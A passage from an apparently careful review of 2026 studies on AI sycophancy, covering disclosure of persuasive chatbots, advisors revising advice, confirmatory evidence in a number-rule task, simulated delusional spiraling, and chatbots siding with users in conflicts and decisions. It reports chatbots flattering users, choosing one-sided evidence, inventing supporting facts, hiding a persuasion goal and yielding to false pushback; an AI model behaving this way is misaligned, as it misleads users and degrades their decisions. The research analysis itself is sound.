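The AI label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group recognized they were talking to a chatbot. The full disclosure halved the shift. It quoted the position the chatbot would defend, its method and the instruction to conceal its goal, so people knew what to look out for. People who saw it also silently argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

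The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, and Cain and Banker's objection applies to it. Few companies would tell users that their chatbot had orders to hide its purpose, and a milder statement might do much less. The disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence but may not have improved anyone's judgment. Policy opinions can't be checked against correct answers, and people who discount a persuasive chatbot may discount true facts along with misleading ones. None of the three experiments measured accuracy, so whether an AI advisor's disclosure leads to better decisions is still untested.

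### When the advisor changes its advice

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities advised the public against wearing masks, then recommended them within months. An expert who revises their advice may look ignorant, but one who never does may look biased. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studies this dilemma with a mathematical model and an experiment.

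In the model, a hidden pot is either blue or red, with equal probability, and keeps its color throughout. A blue pot contains three blue balls and two red ones, and a red pot contains three red balls and two blue ones. In each round the advisor draws three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and tells the judge "blue" or "red". The judge then guesses the color of the pot. An unbiased advisor gains when the judge is right. A biased advisor gains when the judge guesses one particular color, whatever the pot's color. The judge doesn't know which kind of advisor she has.

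A biased advisor never changes its hint, so a change is good evidence that the advisor is honest. But an honest advisor changes its hint only when the balls it has seen so far are almost evenly split, so the new hint rests on weak evidence. A repeated hint may rest on strong evidence, but it may also come from bias.

If the judge has no other information, neither problem should stop her from following the hint. A biased advisor's hint is right half the time, the same as a guess, and an honest advisor's hint is right more often.

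This changes if the judge can draw balls herself. Each blue ball multiplies the odds that the pot is blue by 1.5, and each red ball divides them by 1.5. After an honest advisor switches to blue, it can have seen at most three more blue balls than red. If the judge has drawn four more red balls than blue, the combined draws make red at least 60% likely, and she should ignore the hint. She may also be right to reject a hint that the advisor keeps repeating when her own draws contradict it.

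In the experiment, 262 people at Waseda University in Tokyo played for 10 or 20 rounds. Judges did not learn the pot's color until the end. Judges with no draws of their own followed about 75% of the hints from a human advisor who might be biased, compared with the 100% that the model predicts.

The next table shows how changes and repetitions affected the log odds that a judge with no draws of their own would follow a hint. For a judge who would otherwise follow 75% of hints, an effect of −0.85 lowers the rate to about 56%, and an effect of −0.25 lowers it to about 70%.

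| Advisor | The hint has just changed | Each further repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Person who may be biased | −0.85 | −0.25 |
| Person known to be unbiased | −0.93 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Algorithm that may be biased | −0.75 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Algorithm known to be unbiased | −0.54 (not significant) | +0.25 (not significant) |

Judges penalized human advisors both for changing a hint and for repeating it. By these estimates, an advisor who had given the same hint three times would lose more trust by switching than by repeating it, but one who had given it four times would lose more by repeating it. The penalty for repetition disappeared when judges knew that the advisor was unbiased, which supports the view that they took repetition as a sign of bias. Judges also thought that advisors who had changed their hints more often were more likely to be honest, but they were still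 less likely to follow a hint that had just changed.

Some of this distrust may have been sensible. In the model, honest advisors use all the balls they have seen, but the human advisors relied mainly on the latest three, and about 90% of their hints matched the majority of those three. If an advisor like this says "blue" four times and then "red", the earlier hints outweigh the new one, and the judge does better to stay with blue. Kamijo and colleagues point out that this habit can't explain the penalty for repetition, but it could explain part of the penalty for switching. Even when judges had no draws of their own, they followed correct hints more often than wrong ones, so they must have learned something useful from the pattern of hints.

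### Whether people forgive an algorithm

Kamijo and colleagues conclude that the dilemma is milder with an algorithm, and suggest that expert committees could use algorithmic advice to restore trust. Judges followed advice from algorithms about 6 percentage points more often than advice from people, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Telling judges that the advisor was unbiased significantly raised compliance, by about 8 percentage points.

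The evidence that people forgive an algorithm for changing its advice is weak. When the algorithm might be biased, the penalty for a changed hint was significant and almost as large as for a human advisor. The penalty was not significant when judges knew the algorithm was unbiased, but only 18 people were in that condition, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a penalty. Judges also knew that the algorithm gave the opposite of its intended hint 10% of the time, so a sudden change could have been an error.

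Judges also placed most of their extra trust in the biased algorithms. They followed biased algorithms 15 points more often than biased people, but unbiased algorithms only 3 points more often than unbiased people, which was not significant. This didn't hurt them here, because a biased hint was no worse than a guess, but it could hurt a judge with information of her own. Judges advised by algorithms guessed the pot's color correctly about 10 points more often than judges advised by people, but the algorithms' hints were also about 9 points more accurate. Better advice could therefore explain most of the gain, and neither difference was clearly significant.

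In another condition, the advisors were people who might be biased, and judges drew one ball of their own each round. These judges followed hints about as often overall as judges without draws, but they were much more likely to follow a hint that agreed with the balls they had seen so far. They also accepted fewer wrong hints. As in the medical study, independent information helped people decide when to reject advice.

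The algorithms in this experiment followed a few simple rules, which the judges had read, including the chance that the algorithm was biased. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see its instructions or know whose interests they serve, so its repeated advice may look as suspicious as a person's. But a chatbot can explain why it changed its answer, unlike the advisors in this experiment. A good explanation might reduce the penalty for revising advice, but a chatbot may also change its answer just because the user objected, in which case the new answer deserves no extra trust.

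## Assistants that supply evidence for the user's guess: a number-rule task

A sycophantic AI system can favor what the user believes without stating anything false. Someone who suspects that a food gives her headaches might ask a chatbot and get three real studies that support her, with no mention of a dozen that found no link. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how evidence selected this way would affect a careful reasoner's beliefs, then tested the prediction on people.

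### Wason's task with a chatbot

The experiment adapts a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three, telling them each time whether the set fit. The rule was any increasing sequence, but people tended to guess something narrower, such as increasing even numbers. They might then try 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so a "yes" is encouraging but doesn't show which is correct. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 were right eventually.

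Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all even numbers", in any order and with any gaps, and had 557 people work on it with a chatbot over three rounds. Participants stated their guess at the rule and rated how likely it was to be right. Guesses that were too narrow, such as "even numbers increasing by 2", or too broad, such as "any three numbers", counted as wrong.

The chatbot behaved in one of five ways. It gave random sequences of even numbers regardless of the participant's guess, gave examples that confirmed the guess, gave examples that contradicted it, followed a prompt to be agreeable, or ran as a GPT model without special instructions.

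### How true examples can mislead

Suppose a user is choosing between two rules. Rule A, "even numbers going up by two", allows 10 equally likely sequences. Rule B, "even numbers", allows 100, including those 10. She thinks A has a probability of 0.6, and the chatbot shows her 8, 10, 12. Any particular sequence of this kind has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under A and a 1 in 100 chance under B, so by Bayes' rule her belief in A becomes

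(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.9375, or about 0.94

Two more examples like this would take her above 0.999. She would be right to update this way if the true rule had generated the examples, because under B nine out of ten examples would fall outside A and rule A out. But the chatbot drew its example from A because she had said A, and would have done so whichever rule was true. If she had known this, she would have considered the example equally likely under both rules and stayed at 0.6.

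Now suppose she states each rule as often as she believes it, so she says A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. When she says A, her belief in A rises to 0.9375. When she says B, the chatbot draws from B's 100 sequences. One time in ten the example also fits A, and her belief in A again becomes 0.9375. Otherwise it drops to zero. Her average belief in A is therefore

0.6 × 0.9375 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9375 = 0.6

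Each conversation leaves her more certain of her guess, but on average she is no closer to the truth. Checking the chatbot's facts wouldn't help, because 8, 10, 12 does fit the rule. The problem is that she never sees a sequence such as 14, 4, 30.

This reasoner is ideal except that she treats the examples as independent evidence. People seem to make a similar mistake. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) showed some people the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute and asked them to predict how many jurors, who had seen both sides, would favor the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned toward the side they had seen, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than people who had seen both sides. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people,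 found that one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

### Who found the rule

| Chatbot's behavior | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid examples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
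| Examples that confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default model | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With the agreeable prompt, 11.8% found the rule.

People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule as those with the default model. Most of them still failed, but they had stopped believing in their wrong guess. Their confidence fell by an average of 57 points, so it must have averaged at least 57 at the start. If people with the default model started at about the same level, their average confidence ended above 60, although 94% of them were wrong.

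The difference between the contradicting and confirming chatbots was not statistically significant (p = .143), and the confidence interval ran from 3 points in favor of confirmation to 14.5 in favor of contradiction. Random examples had a clearer advantage over contradicting ones. Calculated from the percentages, the counts were 28 of 95 people with random examples and 14 of 99 with contradicting ones, a difference unlikely to be chance. One possible reason is that an example chosen to contradict a guess still depends on the guess, whereas random examples show how wide the rule is. The contradicting chatbot may also have been poor at contradicting guesses, since people's confidence fell only about a third as far as it did with random examples.

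Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default model behaved like the chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. The confidence ratings support this well, because both of these chatbots raised confidence slightly while the contradicting one lowered it a lot. The discovery rates support it less well. The researchers treated two rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 points, yet they counted a smaller difference, the 8.2 points between the default model and the contradicting chatbot, as significant (p = .043, one-sided test).

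### What the task leaves open

In the experiment, people who used the default model did worse at finding the rule than people who saw random examples. There was no group without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show that the default model made people worse at the task than they would have been alone.

Those random examples came from a program that already had the right answer. An assistant asked about an open question has no such source. It could choose from the available evidence without regard to the user's opinion, but that evidence may be skewed. The rule used in the task also made random examples more effective, because people's guesses were much narrower than the true rule and most even-number sequences contradicted them. If rule B in the worked example had allowed 12 sequences instead of 100, only one random example in six would have ruled out A.

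Uneven dropout is a smaller problem. In the random-examples group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Even if everyone missing from the random-examples group had failed to find the rule, the group's discovery rate would have been about 25%. If the missing people's confidence had not changed, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

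Three rounds with an abstract rule also reveal little about beliefs that people hold strongly or have reasons to defend. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a measurably sycophantic model still improved accuracy in practical choices on average, apparently because it also supplied useful information.

The experiment tested only one default model, but two other papers give reason to expect similar behavior from others. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) reports that language models that mostly test examples of their own guess succeed less often at rule-discovery games. A model that looks for confirmation of its own guess may well supply confirmation of a user's. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that models defer to false beliefs because they give a user's assertion too much weight as evidence. The models in that study kept deferring even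 when there was no approval to gain. The internal components involved in this deference also help models learn from information in a conversation, so training that reduces sycophancy could make them worse at accepting valid corrections.

A user could also keep her guess to herself. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is. In the worked example, a chatbot that doesn't know which rule she favors can't draw its examples from that rule.

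### When the conversation goes on for a hundred rounds

In a longer conversation, the chatbot's evidence changes what the user says next, which in turn changes the evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A user starts out undecided about a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she says the claim is true or false, with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot receives two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. Some of the time it reports one of them at random. The rest of the time it gives the reply that best supports her stated opinion, which may be invented. She updates her belief as if the chatbot were always impartial.

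Each reply changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, as each ball did in Kamijo and colleagues' experiment, so she reaches 99% confidence in the false view once she has heard twelve more replies for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became this confident in the false view with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that was always sycophantic. A chatbot that invented replies at random misled fewer people than one that invented them to agree with the user, so the feedback loop added to the harm done by the false statements.

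Forbidding false statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Only 40% of facts support the false view, but a chatbot that can choose between two facts will find at least one that supports it 64% of the time. A truthful chatbot will therefore give a user who keeps stating the false view more support than contradiction if more than about 42% of its replies are sycophantic. For a chatbot that can invent facts, the threshold is 17%. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50 to 70% of the time, though those models are now old.

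They also simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimates during the conversation how often its replies are sycophantic. Her risk was far lower. The scale on the chart of her results stops at 1.5%, compared with 60% on the chart for naive users, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Her risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot, which protected her from the false view but left her undecided. Truthful chatbots misled informed users more often than inventive ones did, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

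The paper's title makes ideal reasoners sound more vulnerable than they are. If a user starts at 50% and understands how the chatbot works, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Most of the danger in the model comes from the naive user's belief that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reasonably reply that even a very small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

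Real users who know about the bias probably do worse than the simulated ones. The warning banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence, and they cite a study of political discussions that also found warnings ineffective. People who read such a warning learn only that the chatbot might be biased, while the simulated informed user can calculate how far to discount each reply. Chandra and colleagues also point to two men who suspected that their chatbots were flattering them but later became more deluded.

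Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, added a second person who talks to the user afterwards and assumes she is an ordinary honest source. Informed users almost never became deluded, but they affected this person 85 to 95% as much as naive users did. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but not the people she talks to. However, he measures the effect as the difference from what the second person would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. An informed user who ignores a sycophantic chatbot learns little and has little to pass on, which this measure counts as harm even if she misleads nobody. Much of the effect may therefore be knowledge that the second person never received.

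*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents another mathematical model, in which strong outside evidence can reverse a false belief that such a feedback loop has locked in.

Evidence from real conversations is consistent with a feedback loop but can't establish one. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of whom had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fit the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. The person had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot, but the chatbot's effect on the person lasted longer. The evidence is limited because most of these people came from a support group for those who felt chatbots had harmed them, and because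 an outside event could have affected both sides of a conversation. The strongest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues leave this out, because their chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion.

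## Assistants that take the user's side: personal conflicts and thirty decision tasks

The number-rule task had a correct answer, but people also ask chatbots about things that have no clear answer, such as whether they were wrong to shout at a brother or how much of their savings to put into shares. Two large experiments from 2026 tested how a sycophantic chatbot affects people's judgment in such cases, and the results seem to conflict. In one, people became more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to make amends. In the other, the chatbot favored whatever people were already inclined to do, yet their choices moved away from that inclination.

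### Taking sides in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants didn't know about the vote. They read a reply that either endorsed the behavior or disapproved of it, and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

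In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either took their side or didn't. The table shows how much higher or lower the people with the sycophantic advisor scored than the others, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in two tones | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
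| Imagined conflict, with two source labels | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The percentage changes in the paper imply that people in the first experiment averaged about 3.3 after the critical reply and 5.3 after the sycophantic one, so a single reply determined whether the average person thought they were more wrong than right. The effect on people's own conflicts was smaller, perhaps because they knew the whole story and had already thought about it. Their willingness to repair the relationship was about 4.9 with the critical model and 4.4 with the sycophantic one. The messages participants wrote fit these ratings. Among those who received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received support.

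Only the imagined conflicts have anything like a correct answer, the forum's verdict. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so people who became more convinced they were right weren't necessarily mistaken. The critical model may also have persuaded some people to apologize for things that weren't their fault.

The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, making them either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The second labeled the same replies as coming from a person or from an AI system. Neither change significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither weakened the effect of sycophancy. People trusted replies labeled as AI less and rated them lower, but those replies influenced them just as much. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the advisor was objective, and participants often described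 the sycophantic models as objective or fair.

### How often models affirm their users

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models, all now old, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models did so "48% more", which seems to mean 48 percentage points because the chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. If so, the average model endorsed the action about 87% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, also appears to be a difference in percentage points. The models endorsed the writer in 51% of 2,000 cases where the Reddit forum had condemned them, and endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts such as deceiving an employer.

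These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. On the advice questions, that left a median of 885 replies per model and excluded the many that took no clear side.

Maier and colleagues object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people are expected to argue. But Cheng and colleagues report similar results with other baselines, including the judgments of paid online workers. In Maier's own experiment on charitable donations, where human and AI advisors used the same kind of live chat, GPT-5.5 affirmed what the user planned to do in 87% of conversations, and human advisors did so in 47%. The gap is therefore not just due to Reddit's norms. Still, people often agree with each other too, and only 3% of the human advisors openly challenged the other person's plan.

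### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann studied how a sycophantic chatbot affects people's decisions, compared with having no chatbot. In March 2026, 1,510 people each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of thirty. For example, they divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimated a tax bill, or shared $3 with a stranger. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier economics study, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the decision affected real payments.

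Participants read about the decision, answered two comprehension questions, and said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided immediately or first chatted for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The standard chatbot had instructions meant to imitate products such as ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions plus a line telling it to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the suggested opening message revealed the person's leaning. Each participant faced all three conditions at least three times.

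To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the options and had another AI model record which arguments came up. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument when it favored the person's leaning, and about 62% of the arguments it raised were on the person's side. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to mention a favorable argument, and 77% of the arguments it raised were on the person's side.

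Participants reported which way they leaned, not a first estimate, so weight of advice cannot be calculated. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared people who leaned toward a high answer with people who leaned toward a low one. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. If a chatbot encourages people to go further in the direction they favor, this gap should grow. The researchers call this widening polarization.

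| Chatbot | Shift among people leaning high | Shift among people leaning low | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The standard chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. It also reduced people's errors on the seven tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with no chatbot. The additional sycophancy canceled the effect on the gap but did not push choices further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

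Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82.3% predicted that it would widen the gap. Only six researchers predicted both findings, that the chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy in itself would push them apart.

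The researchers attribute this to the standard chatbot giving people useful information as well as flattery. Two of their sample conversations are about a game in which three people secretly decide how much of $3 to put into a shared fund, which is multiplied by 1.2 and split equally. One participant, who was leaning toward a small contribution, asked the standard chatbot about the payoffs. It said that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver, but that everyone would gain if all three contributed fully. The participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning told the more sycophantic chatbot that people tend to be ungenerous. It advised trusting that instinct, and the participant put in nothing. These conversations illustrate the difference in content, but two hand-picked examples are weak evidence.

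Extra time to think doesn't explain the result, because conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot lasted just as long. Confusion doesn't explain it either. People who answer at random end up nearer the middle on average, which could bring choices together but wouldn't have made them more accurate.

The 0.22 figure may still overstate the effect. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so someone who had already settled on one could not move further toward it. When the researchers replaced those choices with ratings of how likely each option was to be better, the average effect fell to 0.13.

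Closer choices aren't always better, either. Two people with different attitudes to risk should invest differently, and a chatbot that nudges both toward the middle may help neither. For decisions that depend on personal preferences, Conlon and Schwardmann rely on how certain people were that they had chosen well. The standard chatbot raised this certainty by 0.12 standard deviations, and they conclude that it improved these decisions too. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty even more, while it seems to have reduced errors less, though this difference was not always significant. Reassurance can evidently make people more certain without making them more accurate, so certainty is weak evidence of a better decision.

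### Why the two experiments differ

The experiments used different comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared an advisor that approved of people's behavior with one that disapproved. They had no group without advice and no neutral advisor, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So their results can't show how much of the difference came from the advisor's approval and how much from its disapproval.

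Both experiments found that a more sycophantic advisor left people more firmly on their own side than a less sycophantic one did, which is the only comparison the two have in common. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, the gap between the two groups' choices was 0.18 standard deviations wider than with the standard version. They also compared both chatbots with no chatbot, and that comparison produced the surprising result.

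A test with a neutral advisor suggests that criticism accounts for part of Cheng's effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with one whose replies had the affirming language removed. Among 1,099 people, talking to the sycophantic version did not significantly increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict, or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. However, someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, so this does not directly contradict Cheng's result.

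The same team had 1,364 people use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot, for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one.

Research on political conversations is more worrying. Rathje and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* included a control group that chatted about owning dogs and cats. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their views, told to question them, or given no special instructions. The second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 1,019 people and GPT-5.

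The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann report that models without special instructions had no effect, which fits their own finding that a standard chatbot does not polarize people. But in politics, unlike in the thirty decisions, a strongly sycophantic chatbot seems to have left people with more extreme views than they would have had without it.

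A second difference is that Cheng and Rathje measured attitudes and intentions, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, most of them with money at stake. People risk no money by reporting that they feel in the right. One of Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggests that this difference may matter. Their standard chatbot brought choices closer together, but it did not significantly change how sure people were that the best choice lay on the side they had favored (the effect was −0.05 standard deviations). The conversation seems to have affected how extreme people's choices were more than which side they thought was right, and Cheng and colleagues' questions were closer to the latter.

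The advice probably also differed in how much useful information it contained. A chatbot can calculate the payoffs in a game or explain how a tax schedule works. In a quarrel, it has heard only the user's account, and the most useful thing it can add is how the other person might see the matter. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's view.

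The choice of content seems to matter more than flattery in all three studies. In the political conversations, the effect on attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, as the Bayesian account by Batista and Griffiths would predict. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments best predicted a chatbot's effect on choices, and flattery was the worst predictor. Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer tone made no difference. Making a model less gushing without changing which arguments it selects would probably do little to improve users' judgment.

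The strength of the sycophancy is a less convincing explanation, since both teams checked that their chatbots were realistic. Cheng's sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading products did, and Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models. But models may be more sycophantic in some conversations than in others. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice.

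People also have more to defend in a quarrel, because they have already acted and somebody they know is upset. Some of the thirty decisions raised moral questions, and the standard chatbot did not polarize people on those either, but they involved future choices that affected strangers. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

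### Whether people prefer an advisor who agrees

Participants in Cheng's experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the advisor more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because it brings users back. Rathje and colleagues also found that people chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones and saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

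Both studies compared an advisor that supported the user with one that opposed them. People may simply dislike criticism from a chatbot, and might have been just as happy with a neutral one.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, without labels, and then choose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice. Apparently, many people prefer a pleasant conversation even when they can distinguish it from an objective one.

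This preference may have drawbacks that people don't notice when they choose. In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those with the neutral one. But they became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

People don't seem to want more sycophancy than they already get, though. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a marginally significant difference. The model mattered more to them, and they were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o.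 The researchers suggest that companies may already have found the level of sycophancy that users like best. All 54 other models they tested favored the user's side, but the newer ones were not significantly more sycophantic than those from 2024.

In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*) varied an assistant's friendliness and sycophancy separately. When the assistant was already friendly, sycophancy made it seem less authentic, which lowered trust.

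These findings are consistent if people dislike an assistant that is much less agreeable than current products but gain nothing from one that is more agreeable. A company that follows its users' ratings would then have no reason to make its models more or less sycophantic.

Ratings also matter because companies use them in training. A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it when they compare two replies and pick the better one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this using three collections of such comparisons. The researchers, at Meta, had an AI model grade how strongly each reply validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation.

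In the three collections, people preferred the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was therefore accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that people teach models to flatter them.

One exception relevant to quarrels comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' replies. When the user had made an unfounded claim about a moral or personal matter, voters favored the more validating reply by 23.4 points. In a dataset from paid workers who imagined themselves as the user, the margin was 3.4 points. In another, designed to capture the values of people in five countries, voters slightly preferred the less validating reply. So people don't always reward unjustified agreement,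 but voters on an open website seem to do so in the kind of conversation that Cheng and colleagues studied.

Giving a model information about the user can also increase sycophancy. Across 14 models, inserting a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Assistants that remember their users may therefore be more sycophantic than those in most of these experiments, which had no memory of the user.

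### Approval compared with accuracy

If people like agreeable assistants, they may give higher ratings to less reliable ones. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to judge claims on their merits and change its position only if the user gave a good reason. Another had instructions to be mildly sycophantic, a third to be strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions.

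The researchers first tested the models without human participants. On general knowledge questions with no pressure from a user, all four versions scored 53 to 54%. The versions differed greatly on another set of questions, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The other two columns of the table come from studies with people.

| Version | Correct after pushback | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | Improvement in the user's writing (0 to 5 scale) |
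|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

In one study, 200 people each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one, which had no special instructions, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, all on five-point scales. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, which supports the idea that people don't want more agreement than they already get. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions.

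In the other study, 198 people drafted two emails, received feedback and revised them. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, while those who used the mildly sycophantic one added 7. But when another AI model graded the final emails, their quality did not differ significantly. The emails were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager, so they may have left little for better feedback to improve.

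Naveed and Fain call the difference between reliability and ratings an accuracy-approval gap. Their results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy scores come from factual questions put to the models, while the ratings come from people discussing opinions. Those people had no chance to find out that the objective version was more reliable, and they might have liked it better if it had saved them from a mistake. The instructions that changed its willingness to disagree also changed its manner, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both problems.

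The study shows that a company can't infer accuracy from satisfaction. The version that gave in to almost every false challenge got about the same ratings as the ordinary one, and better ratings than the version that usually stood firm.

In a study under way at MIT, researchers intend to measure how AI sycophancy affects the quality of people's decisions. According to LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, they distinguish flattering wording from answers that shift away from the facts toward what the user believes, and plan to adjust both in the AI's replies. They have not yet reported results.

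### Better-liked advice and the same donation

People's approval of an advisor is also a poor predictor of how much it influences them. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated the AI advisor about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human one for trustworthiness and quality of advice.

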